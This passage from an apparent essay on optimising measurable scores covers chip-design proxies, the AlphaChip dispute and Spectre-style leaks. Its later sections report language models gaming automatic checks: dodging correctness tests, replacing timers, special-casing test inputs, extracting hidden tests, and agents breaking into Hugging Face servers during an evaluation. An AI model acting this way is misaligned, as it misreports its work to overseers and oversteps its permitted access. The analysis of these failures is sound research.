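3. While the processor waits for the length to arrive, it guesses that the check will succeed. It reads the secret byte and uses its value to pick which entry of a second table to fetch.
4. The length arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards its results. The table entry stays in the cache.
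5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 possible entries. If entry 84 is the fast one, the secret byte is 84, the code for the letter T.

Kocher and colleagues read the entire memory of a test program by repeating such steps. Their attacks worked on processors from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based phone chips. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the browser running it.

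Meltdown relies on a different shortcut. When a program tried to read memory reserved for the operating system, some processors, mainly Intel's, kept running its instructions for a moment before blocking the read, long enough to leave traces of the forbidden data in the cache. *Meltdown* (2018) reports successful attacks on laptops, desktops and rented cloud machines.

These processors could pass the usual design checks. They produced correct results, and engineers could measure their speed and power use. Comparing them with a reference model would not have exposed the leak, because instruction sets did not define what a processor may reveal through its timing. Kocher and colleagues blame the industry's "longstanding focus" on maximising performance and want future instruction sets to include guidance on security.

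This did not require any disagreement about values, since no buyer wanted a processor that leaked passwords. The claim that the score included everything that mattered was false. Security is hard to add to the score because engineers cannot count leaks they have not yet discovered. Designers chose the quantities in a chip's score, such as power use, partly because they are easy to measure.

Human engineers created these flaws without AI. Rewarding an AI system for speed would also favour using speculative execution and removing any defence that slowed the chip down, unless a separate check required that defence. A stronger search could therefore make this kind of omission worse, although no one has documented an AI-designed processor with such a flaw.

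Designers have also repeated the omission since 2018. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that academic researchers found processors from SiFive and T-Head vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, and extracted protected memory from one at 338 bytes per second. In September 2026 the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a new variant that affected every Intel, AMD and Arm processor the group evaluated, according to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*.

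### What the fixes cost

Most fixes for these attacks make the processor or operating system do extra work, such as clearing stored predictions when it switches between programs. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, measured how much the fixes slow down eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. He ran Linux with its default protections, then turned them off one at a time.

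| Type of work | Slowdown from the default protections |
|---|---|
| Frequent requests to the operating system | over 30% on older Intel processors, under 3% on the latest |
| JavaScript in the Firefox browser | 15–25%, with little improvement on newer processors |
| Programs inside virtual machines | within about 3%, too small to separate from noise |
| Heavy calculation in a single program | usually within 0.5%, never more than 2% |

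The slowdown from security fixes depends on the workload. A laboratory running simulations would hardly notice it, while web applications on the same machine might run a fifth slower. A benchmark made up only of heavy calculation would show almost no slowdown.

Linux's developers also chose to leave some protections off. Behrens explains that completely blocking one family of attacks requires turning off hyperthreading, a feature that lets one processor core run two tasks at once. Linux keeps it on even for vulnerable processors, because developers considered the risk acceptable given how much speed would be lost by turning it off. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) calls the default software fixes "likely the optimum between potential attacks and reasonable performance" for most users. That optimum depends on how much speed a user would give up for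 a lower risk of data theft, and a bank could reasonably give up more or less than a person playing games at home.

Companies facing the same flaw don't always make the same choice. In 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan at MIT found a way around some existing Spectre defences. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that on one AMD system they obtained the file containing the administrator's scrambled password in five of ten attempts, reading about five bytes per second. AMD released a patch. Intel decided against further protection, arguing that a real attack would depend on too many conditions. Both companies could read the same measurements, so their choices differed because of how likely the attack was to work on their own chips and how much risk each was willing to accept.

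### How chips differ from human welfare

A defender of the proposal can accept all of this and reply that such disagreements are few, explicit and negotiable. Buyers can compare chips on a handful of quantities, many of which they can convert into money. Unlike the citizens of a country, who must share one climate policy, buyers don't have to agree on a single w, because a company can sell design A to data centres and design B to laptop makers.

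People can also revisit these choices. An administrator can change a server's power setting or switch off its Spectre protections, and *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) argues that the industry has the ability and responsibility to reconsider security trade-offs. Better engineering can also reduce the conflict between security and speed. The fall from over 30 per cent to under 3 per cent in Behrens's operating-system tests came mainly from newer processors that did not need the fixes that slow performance most.

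This reply is convincing for trade-offs that people know about. It is weaker for omissions, since nobody can negotiate over a leak before someone discovers it. The people who set the weights may also not bear the losses. For example, a patient whose hospital rents cloud servers has no say in how the cloud company configures its processors.

Eckersley offers a way to identify how chips differ from welfare. He is concerned with goals that "cannot be reduced to each other", and draws on proofs from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One of the earliest is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. It starts with a billion people who have excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100. Suppose their welfare rises to 101 and 99 billion more people are added with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. No one has lost anything, so this does not seem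 to make the world worse. Now suppose everyone has a welfare of 3 instead. The total rises from 200 billion to 300 billion and the inequality disappears, which seems better. Yet most people think that 100 billion lives barely worth living are worse than the original billion excellent lives.

These judgements form a loop. A utility function consistent with all of them would have to assign values that never fall around the loop, rise at least once, and end where they began, which is impossible. Eckersley cites other proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that reach the same result from different sets of widely shared principles. Eckersley argues that learning values from people's choices does not remove the difficulty, because the same conflicts will show up in those choices.

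Picking a weight between total and average welfare does not solve the problem either. Suppose a planner adds total welfare to 8 billion times average welfare. For 8 billion people at a welfare of 10, each part contributes 80 billion, for a score of 160 billion. A population of 800 billion at a welfare of 1 would score 808 billion, with only 8 billion coming from the average. A weight that balances the two parts for today's population gives average welfare almost no influence in the larger one. Eckersley makes this point about any fixed exchange rate between a total and an average.

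A fixed w can also become unsuitable when engineers move from servers to phones, but they can choose a new w for each product. More importantly, the ranking w produces doesn't conflict with any deeply held principle. Any value of w puts designs A, B and C in a consistent order, and at worst a buyer gets an unsuitable chip. Trading speed against power is therefore a different kind of problem from ranking populations, even though both need a utility function.

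Chip design as a whole differs only in degree from fields where value judgements are more obvious. Designers also decide how well a processor protects the data of people who never chose it. Someone who believes that no gain in speed justifies exposing a patient's records would reject any exchange rate between speed and privacy. Eckersley's argument concerns high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as allocating medical care, but he does not exempt low-stakes decisions, because they can violate the same principles.

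The first premise is therefore true of efficiency in a narrow sense, once people have chosen the weights and the workload, but it is false if "objective" means that the score includes everything of value.

Eckersley's remedy is to let a system treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. To escape a loop like Parfit's, it must leave at least two of the comparisons open. It could then ask a person to decide. Chip engineers can already do something similar by having the search return a Pareto front and choosing from it themselves, without building w into the search. This works for speed, power and area, but it gets harder as people add other things they care about. Google Cloud recommends no more than three to five measures, because with too many, almost every candidate is best at something. None of the measures would cover a leak that nobody has discovered.

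## Where the layout score and the finished chip disagree

The argument's second premise is that a score still reflects what people want when a powerful search optimises it. Chip placement is a good test of this because researchers can score a layout, complete the rest of the design and check whether the score predicted the result. They can do this without first agreeing on how much a saving in power matters. If a better score usually leads to shorter wires, faster signals and lower power, the premise holds for placement.

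### Why placement programs use estimates

A search that tries thousands of layouts can't finish the design for each one. Uchendu and colleagues let their system try 2,000 layouts per circuit. Placing the standard cells and scoring the result took between 52 and 190 seconds per layout, so a full run took from just over one day to four and a half days. They say the rest of the design flow, including routing and timing repair, can take weeks for a realistic chip. Even at one day per layout, 2,000 layouts would take about five and a half years.

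Placement programs therefore rely on HPWL, the estimate based on the smallest box around each group of connected pins. It comes in two versions. Full HPWL counts every pin, so the program has to place the standard cells before it can calculate the score. Block-level HPWL counts only the pins on the macros and on fixed points such as the chip's external connections, so the program can calculate it as soon as the macros are in position, using much less computation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *EGGPlacer* that most macro placers based on machine learning optimise the block-level version.

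Even full HPWL can underestimate the wire length of a single net. Suppose a net has four pins at the corners of a 4 by 4 square. Half the perimeter of the square is 4 + 4 = 8. Because chip wires run horizontally and vertically, the shortest wiring that joins all four pins has a length of 12, for example along three sides of the square, so the estimate is a third too low.

An error like this can lead a program to choose the wrong layout. Suppose the four pins could instead go in a straight row, 3 units apart. The box is then 9 wide with no height, so the HPWL is 9, and a straight wire of length 9 joins the pins. A program that minimises HPWL still picks the square, which has an HPWL of 8 but needs 12 units of wire. This makes the proxy hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

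A real circuit has thousands of nets or more, and many of these errors may cancel out. Researchers can only find out by finishing the layouts and measuring them.

### What ChiPBench found

For a long time, academic researchers could often calculate a layout's HPWL but not its final timing or power, because many public test circuits lacked the files that a design program needs to complete a chip. To address this, *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test suite called ChiPBench. The team collected 20 open-source circuits, from a camera interface with 332 cells to a design with 859,382, and built each one from its original Verilog code.

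They then ran six placement programs that they class as AI-based, including older search methods as well as neural networks. OpenROAD, an open-source design tool, completed every layout in the same way. Its own macro placer is the baseline, set to 1 in every column below. Lower values are better, and "total lateness" is the sum of the negative slack, or how late signals arrive.

| Placer | Block-level HPWL | Full HPWL | Final wirelength | Total lateness | Power |
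|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.01 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

WireMask-EA had the best block-level score, 35 per cent below the baseline, but its finished layouts needed 10 per cent more wire. AutoDMP produced the shortest wires but had the worst total lateness. MaskPlace had the least lateness, although it came last on all three measures of wire. No program beat the baseline on power.

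Wang and colleagues also calculated correlations between the scores and the final results. Block-level HPWL was only weakly related to final wirelength, timing, power and area. Full HPWL correlated very strongly with final wirelength. But final wirelength was only weakly related to timing, so a program could reduce total wire without making the chip faster.

Suppose one layout has ten wires of length 10, for a total of 100. Another has nine wires of length 7 and one of length 20, for a total of 83. The second layout uses less wire, but its longest connection is twice as long. If that connection carries the slowest signal, the chip must run at a lower clock rate. HPWL adds up the lengths of all the nets, regardless of which ones limit the clock rate.

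For a version of the Ariane processor, AutoDMP's layout had 17 per cent less wire than OpenROAD's and slightly lower power and area, but its total lateness was more than three times as high. Wang and colleagues explain that the design tool had inserted fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that speed up a signal on a long wire. Using fewer buffers saves power and space but makes signals arrive later. MaskPlace's layout for the same processor had 15 per cent more wire than OpenROAD's but 59 per cent less total lateness.

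Full HPWL could also be misleading when the programs placed standard cells instead of macros. DREAMPlace's full HPWL was 2 per cent lower than OpenROAD's, but its total lateness was 4.7 times the baseline.

The macro results come from only eight of the 20 circuits, because the other 12 contain no macros. Every layout also went through the same open-source tool, and a commercial tool might repair late signals differently. Still, the results show that a large gain in the block-level score can come with a worse design.

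### A score that pointed the wrong way

Zhou and colleagues found a stronger disagreement two years later. Their system, EGGPlacer, places macros with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random positions and corrects them step by step. At each step, they can add guidance from a conventional placement program, which quickly arranges the standard cells around the proposed macros and estimates the full wirelength. They can also add guidance from a neural network that predicts how hot the chip will get.

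Switching each kind of guidance on or off gives four variants. Zhou and colleagues ran each variant three times on 20 circuits from a later version of ChiPBench, routed the layouts and averaged the repeats, which left 80 results. They then compared each result with the average for the same circuit. Large circuits have more wire on every measure, so pooling the raw results would have produced a high correlation even if the score did not predict which layout of a given circuit was better.

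The Spearman correlation between block-level half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) and routed wirelength was −0.474, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.692 to −0.209, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Layouts with better (lower) block-level scores tended to end up with more wire.

This is likely because packing macros closely together can shorten the connections between them, but the standard cells then have to fit into the remaining space, and their wires may have to take longer routes. When the researchers added only the guidance from the conventional placer, block-level HPWL rose by 42 per cent on average, but routed wirelength fell by 6 per cent.

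This comparison also explains why the correlation of −0.474 needs careful interpretation. Zhou and colleagues warn against inferring that raising block-level HPWL shortens the wiring, and they do not claim that the relationship holds for other placers. The four variants are versions of one system, and two of them received guidance designed to reduce full wirelength regardless of the block-level score, so a negative correlation among them is not very surprising.

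Their comparison with other programs supports the same conclusion, though. The averages below cover the 20 circuits, but ChipDiffusion's exclude one where its macros overlapped.

| Placer | Block-level HPWL (hundred millions) | Routed wirelength (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| ChipDiffusion | 0.90 | 5.85 |
| EfficientPlace | 1.00 | 5.86 |
| DREAMPlace | 1.46 | 5.48 |
| FlowPlace | 1.68 | 5.26 |
| EGGPlacer | 1.71 | 4.99 |
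| RollPlace | 1.74 | 5.10 |

ChipDiffusion and EfficientPlace had the best block-level scores but produced the most wire on average. Although a few large circuits strongly affect these averages, the two programs also came last when the researchers averaged each program's rank across circuits.

Full HPWL again did better, but how much better depended on the software that placed the standard cells. Its correlation with routed wirelength was 0.660 when DREAMPlace placed them and 0.918 when they were placed by the OpenROAD flow that later routed the chip. The two programs use closely related mathematics, but the same variant came out best under both for only 8 of the 20 circuits. DREAMPlace on its own had lower HPWL than EGGPlacer on 17 circuits, as measured by DREAMPlace, but shorter routed wires on only 9.

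The heat predictor offers a more direct test of how optimisation affects a score. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 960 layouts that they had run through HotSpot, a program that simulates heat flow. The predictor estimated that adding heat guidance to the existing wirelength guidance would lower the peak temperature by 1.020 °C. In the HotSpot simulation, the reduction was 0.278 °C. The predictor therefore overstated the cooling by 0.742 °C, nearly three-quarters of the predicted gain.

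The researchers suggest that the combined guidance led the search to layouts unlike those in the training data, and that the predictor was less accurate on them. This is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law. But the layouts did get slightly cooler, and using the heat guidance without the wirelength guidance reduced the predictor's errors. Only the separate simulation could show whether optimising the proxy had increased or reduced its error.

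### The case for wirelength

Uchendu and colleagues defend wirelength as the standard target for placement because a search can't take weeks to score each layout. They add that final timing and power also depend on later steps, such as adding buffers and distributing the clock signal. A bad result may therefore come from one of those steps rather than the position of the macros. Many public test circuits still lack the files needed to calculate timing and power.

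They also give a physical argument. The power that a circuit uses when its signals change is proportional to

α · C · V² · f

where α is how often signals switch, C is the capacitance (the electric charge the circuit must move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Wires contribute much of the capacitance in modern chips. Suppose they contribute 60 per cent. If a better layout shortens all the wires by 5 per cent, C falls by 3 per cent and so does this part of the power. Shorter wires also have less resistance, which reduces delay.

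This defence applies to full HPWL, measured after the standard cells are in place. It conflicts with the studies by Wang and Zhou less than it first appears, since both also found full HPWL a useful guide to final wirelength. Their criticism applies mainly to block-level HPWL. AlphaChip's wirelength score falls between the full and block-level versions, because AlphaChip places clusters of standard cells before scoring a layout.

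Uchendu and colleagues checked their results by completing the design of four circuits. Compared with DREAMPlace alone, layouts guided by Google's Gemini model had 1 to 3 per cent less routed wire on three circuits and slightly more on the fourth. They also had the smallest area on all four, and power was lower on two circuits and marginally higher on the other two. The gains were small, but optimising wirelength did not seriously worsen area or power.

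In the same tests, using less wire did not always give a better result. On one Ariane circuit, a conventional placer called Hier-RTLMP used 17 per cent more wire than the Gemini-guided system, but its slowest signal had more time to spare. On the largest circuit, Hier-RTLMP used 18 per cent more wire and very slightly less power. Timing on that circuit is hard to interpret because every placer left the same 259,747 pins with late signals.

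Wirelength is therefore a reasonable target for a search, provided someone checks timing and power afterwards. Shorter wires help on average for physical reasons, but the layout with the least wire, which a powerful search will look for, may not be the best one.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, Google's macro placer, is the most prominent attempt to optimise a placement score with AI. Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether it works better than older methods.

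The original paper, which *Nature* published in June 2021, reported that AlphaChip could place macros in under six hours and match or beat human engineers on the main measures of chip quality. Google trained the system on 20 blocks from its own chips and tested it on five more. All 25 designs were private, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiment.

The first challenge came from Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer who had helped review the work. He drafted a paper arguing that established methods did better in a fair comparison. Google declined to publish it and dismissed him in March 2022. He sued, alleging retaliation, and in 2023 a court allowed the case to proceed without deciding who was right about the chips. Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, the *Nature* paper's lead authors, rejected his allegations and called his complaints a campaign of misinformation.

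In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, published a test of AlphaChip, having rebuilt the method from the paper and code that Google had released. The group compared it with human designers, an academic placer, a commercial placer from Cadence and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes, keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. AlphaChip did not outperform the existing methods. Kahng had written a commentary to accompany the original paper. *Nature* retracted the commentary that September, giving as the reason that new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. The journal also attached a note to the original paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question.

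A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum from Google with details that critics had said were missing, including the method's use of initial locations for the components. The chip designer Igor Markov then published a long critique in *Communications of the ACM* that alleged selective reporting and unfair comparisons in the paper. The journal's publisher has since attached a warning to the critique and is investigating its content and the transparency of its disclosures.

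Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied to their critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* in 2024. They objected that the San Diego group had not trained AlphaChip on other designs first, had used about a tenth of the computing power, and had stopped training too early. They also said that the group's test circuits were unrepresentative and that it should have used Google's code instead of writing its own. These are reasonable objections to a test of a learning system, which may do badly simply because it has had too little training.

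The San Diego researchers responded with a new comparison in 2025. They added the earlier training stage and more computing power, dropped the circuits that used older technology, and ran Google's code. Some training runs still failed to settle on a solution, even with twice as many steps. They fully routed the layouts, so the comparison did not depend on a proxy. The wirelengths for three of the circuits are below and are comparable only within a row.

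| Circuit | AlphaChip (rebuilt) | Simulated annealing | Academic placer | Commercial placer | Human designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 465 | 398 | 513 | 405 | 468 |
| BlackParrot | 332 | 289 | 269 | 231 | 259 |
| MemPool | 112 | 115 | 113 | 103 | 108 |

AlphaChip's layouts needed more wire than the commercial placer's on all three circuits. AlphaChip slightly beat the human designers on Ariane and both academic methods on MemPool, but these results give no reason to prefer it to the commercial placer.

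The dispute remained open in 2026. Google had still not published results for AlphaChip on public test circuits, and no independent team had confirmed the original claims in a peer-reviewed paper. Google's defenders can cite the several generations of TPU chips that the company built using AlphaChip. This shows that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse, because Google has not published the comparison.

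Evidence about similar systems is also discouraging. Uchendu and colleagues report that MaskRegulate, which uses reinforcement learning to improve existing layouts, had a full HPWL 35 to 73 per cent higher than that of the latest version of DREAMPlace on eight large circuits. They did not test AlphaChip, though, and took the MaskRegulate figures from another paper.

Engineers can measure wirelength, timing and power, yet after five years experts still disagree about which method is better. Most of their disagreements are about how to compare the methods: which circuits to use, how much training to allow, and which version of each competing program to run. Google also has a commercial interest in the answer and controls the designs that could help settle the dispute.

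Chip placement is less contested than social policy. Almost everyone in this dispute wants shorter wires and faster signals, and they could resolve much of it by running AlphaChip on public circuits under rules agreed in advance. No such test could resolve a disagreement over rent control. But a measurable result leads to public agreement only if outsiders can measure it, so a regulator who allowed AI optimisation wherever success was measurable would have to ask who can check the measurements.

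### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

One response to these problems is to score the hardware itself instead of using estimates. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, tried this in the 1990s. He used an evolutionary search on an FPGA, a rewirable chip, to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit was limited to a 10 by 10 patch of cells and had no clock signal.

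A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip, played it five bursts of each tone and measured the output voltage. Circuits scored higher when their average outputs for the two tones differed more. The program kept the better circuits, combined and mutated them, and tested the next generation. With 50 circuits per generation, 5,000 generations and five seconds per test, the experiment took about two weeks.

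The final circuit separated the tones perfectly, but Thompson found that it depended on some cells with no chain of connections to the output. These cells apparently influenced the rest of the circuit through physical effects that digital designers normally try to suppress. When he moved the evolved circuits to another part of the same chip, the previous best no longer worked as well, and the search needed about 100 more generations to recover full performance. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature.

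Thompson measured what the circuit did, so the experiment involved no faulty estimate. The score left out every other chip, every other patch of the same chip and most temperatures, so it did not penalise a design for depending on the peculiarities of one small piece of silicon.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a stranger result in 2002. They were evolving oscillators, circuits that generate their own regular signal, on a board of transistors joined by programmable switches. The score depended on the output signal, and some circuits scored well without oscillating. These circuits worked as radio receivers. They used parts of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers, so they would have had nothing to amplify elsewhere.

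Both experiments used simple searches that didn't use any knowledge of electronics, so a search can exploit a gap in its score without being intelligent. They also show why ordinary chip design is less exposed to this problem. Engineers restrict circuits to standard gates and clocked signals whose behaviour they can predict, and their timing checks allow for changes in temperature and differences between chips. A program like AlphaChip can't rely on stray signals between neighbouring cells, because it only chooses where each macro goes. These restrictions rule out some efficient designs, but the rest are much more likely to work on another chip.

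### What these failures cost

In all of these cases, a better score came with a worse result on some other measure, which someone found by running another test. Wang and colleagues found AutoDMP's late signals with the timing analysis that engineers run on any design. A company with the same layout would see the problem before paying to manufacture the chip. Its engineers could then try another layout, accept a lower clock rate, or add buffers, which would use some extra power and area.

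A misleading layout score therefore usually leads to extra engineering work or a somewhat worse chip. The loss can be much larger if a problem appears only in finished silicon and the company has to pay for another production run. Even then, the company that chose the score bears most of the loss. Nothing in the placement studies resembles the paperclip story, in which optimising the wrong quantity harms people far outside the task.

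The second premise is false if it means that placement scores can be trusted without further checks. Block-level HPWL failed even when today's programs optimised it only moderately, and full HPWL is a poor guide to timing. A defender could instead apply the premise to the whole design process, in which engineers search with a score that is quick to compute, then accept only the layouts that pass slower and more accurate tests. The evidence supports this version much better.

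Restricting AI to optimising a layout score works only if later tests stay independent of the search. When engineers add a fast approximation of a test to the score, as Zhou and colleagues did with heat, the search can find layouts that score well because of errors in the approximation, so the original test becomes more important. A specialised placer cannot interfere with that test because it only outputs positions, but a language model that can edit files and run programs may be able to tamper with it.

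## How general AI models behave on automatically scored tasks

Unlike a specialised placer, the language models that now do much technical work write code that the scoring program has to run. A model can therefore raise its score by interfering with the scoring as well as by doing the task better.

### Why developers use automatic rewards

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, the reward-based method also used to train AlphaChip. For chatbots, the reward has mostly come from a second model trained to predict human ratings. But raters can miss a mistake in a long program, and they may prefer an answer because it sounds confident or flatters them. Training on their ratings can therefore make a model more pleasing without making it more accurate.

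In mathematics and programming, software can replace human raters. It compares an answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker always gives the same output the same reward, is unaffected by flattery, and can score far more attempts than people could. Developers therefore had good reason to expect fewer of the faults that come with human ratings.

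*ChipSeek* (2025) uses automatically calculated rewards to train a model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A compiler checks that the code is valid, a simulator runs it on test cases, and a synthesis tool checks that it can be converted into a netlist. The model receives rewards for power, delay and area only if the code passes all three checks. Each of these rewards is the reference design's value divided by the new design's, so a design that takes up 80 square micrometres where the reference takes up 100 earns 100/80 = 1.25 for area.

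*Alpha-RTL* (2026) weights valid syntax at 0.1, correct function at 1 and PPA at 10. Its PPA reward is the product of the reference design's area, delay and power, divided by the same product for the new design. Halving the new design's product raises this ratio from 1 to 2 and adds 10 points, ten times the reward for correct function. That is reasonable if the functional tests are complete, because only PPA is then left to improve. If they are incomplete, the model can earn a large reward for a saving that breaks the circuit in a way the tests miss.

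### Faster code for graphics chips

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the calculation in modern AI. A kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Like chips, kernels seem to suit the proposal well, since engineers know what the output should be and can measure how long the kernel takes to produce it.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for AI programming. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness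 check in a number of cases. The company admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Training can make a trick like this common even if the model rarely tries it at first. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and learns from how each one compares with the others. If an attempt earns a reward r, its influence on the model is

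A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, which scores 0 on seven honest attempts and 1 on an eighth where it cheats. The cheating attempt has an A of about 2.65. If four of the honest attempts had succeeded, its A would have been only 0.77, the same as for each honest success.

In *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write kernels, a small model often copied or called the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. The researchers think those attempts were probably the only ones earning a reward. They switched to a more capable model, but it sometimes rewrote only the simple steps and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own functions for the calculation.

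Later benchmarks have counted such exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels submitted by AI agents, or 14.5 per cent of the total. These were the most common reasons:

| Exploit | What the code did | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculated with fewer digits than required, then converted the result back | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | Replaced the function that reports the running time | 3.3% |
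| Untimed work | Ran calculations where the timer did not record them | 2.5% |
| Reused answers | Saved results during the correctness check and replayed them during the timing test | 1.6% |

The kernels in this table that use fewer digits do run faster, and some users might accept the loss of accuracy. The benchmark's designers cared about that loss, but their test was too loose to rule it out. A kernel that replaces the timer may be no faster at all, because its score comes from corrupting the measurement.

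*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the standard test for ReLU was too narrow. ReLU is a common AI calculation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU doesn't change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size and shape of the test input and returned that input unchanged. The kernel passed with a reported speedup of 374 times, but it would have failed if the test had included a negative number.

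Zhang and colleagues retested seven leading models on the benchmark's problems. They added hidden tests that multiplied the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and marked a kernel wrong if it failed on any version. They also compared the kernels with PyTorch running in a faster mode that most engineers would use, but that the original benchmark had not used. GPT-5.5 had the best result, but its average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

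Most of that fall came from the fairer comparison, not from catching cheating. On problems that combine several operations, the fairer comparison reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations such as ReLU, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. The original benchmark could be misleading even when it timed each kernel accurately, because it timed PyTorch with a useful feature turned off.

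The researchers also had to decide what counted as cheating. They varied the values in the hidden tests but kept the shapes of the inputs, because programmers often write kernels for one particular shape. They argued that a kernel that relied on the test's values had failed to solve the general problem. Their decision is sensible, but it required judgement as well as timing measurements. SPEC made a similar judgement when it decided that Intel's tuning had become too narrow. The original score also did not include memory use, and 28 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch did.

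### Code that describes chips

The same thing can happen when a language model writes Verilog. According to *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of Verilog benchmarks, the most common failure of PPA-based scoring is a design that leaves out required functions to save area. For example, an arithmetic circuit may have to raise a warning when a result is too large to store. If no test produces such a result, a model can delete the warning logic, pass every test and get credit for a smaller circuit.

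*GateTruth* scores a working design by comparing its area, delay and power with those of a reference:

PPA = ∛[(reference area / area) × (reference delay / delay) × (reference power / power)]

score = 100 × min(PPA, 1.5) / 1.5

A design that matches the reference on all three measures has a PPA of 1 and scores 66.7. If omitting a function halves its area and nothing else changes, its PPA rises to 1.26 and its score to 84. PPA is capped at 1.5, so savings beyond that point don't raise the score.

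To prevent this, *GateTruth* runs each design on hidden inputs and, for some tasks, uses formal methods to check that the circuit has required properties. It also forbids the agent from editing the tests or the timing limits. *GateTruth* acknowledges that these checks can miss faults in behaviour they don't cover. It counts missing functions as reward hacking whether or not the omission was deliberate, since a model that overlooks a requirement can produce the same circuit as one that drops it to save space.

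*NotSoTiny* (2025) uses a stronger method, formal equivalence checking, to compare model-written Verilog with a correct reference design. The proof covers only a limited number of clock cycles and requires a finished reference. A team designing a new processor may not have one, and would then have to rely more on tests.

There is much more evidence of models gaming scores on GPU kernels than on Verilog. Chip designers also have stronger tools for catching wrong answers than most programmers do. But scoring has the same basic weakness for both kernels and circuits, because leaving out required work makes the measured result look better.

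### METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Hidden tests help only if the model cannot find out what they contain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks. METR summarises its results as a time horizon. A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

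METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

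The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts at the same tasks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row.

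METR believes that the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate might differ with other wording. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks with an automatic scorer. Some of the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

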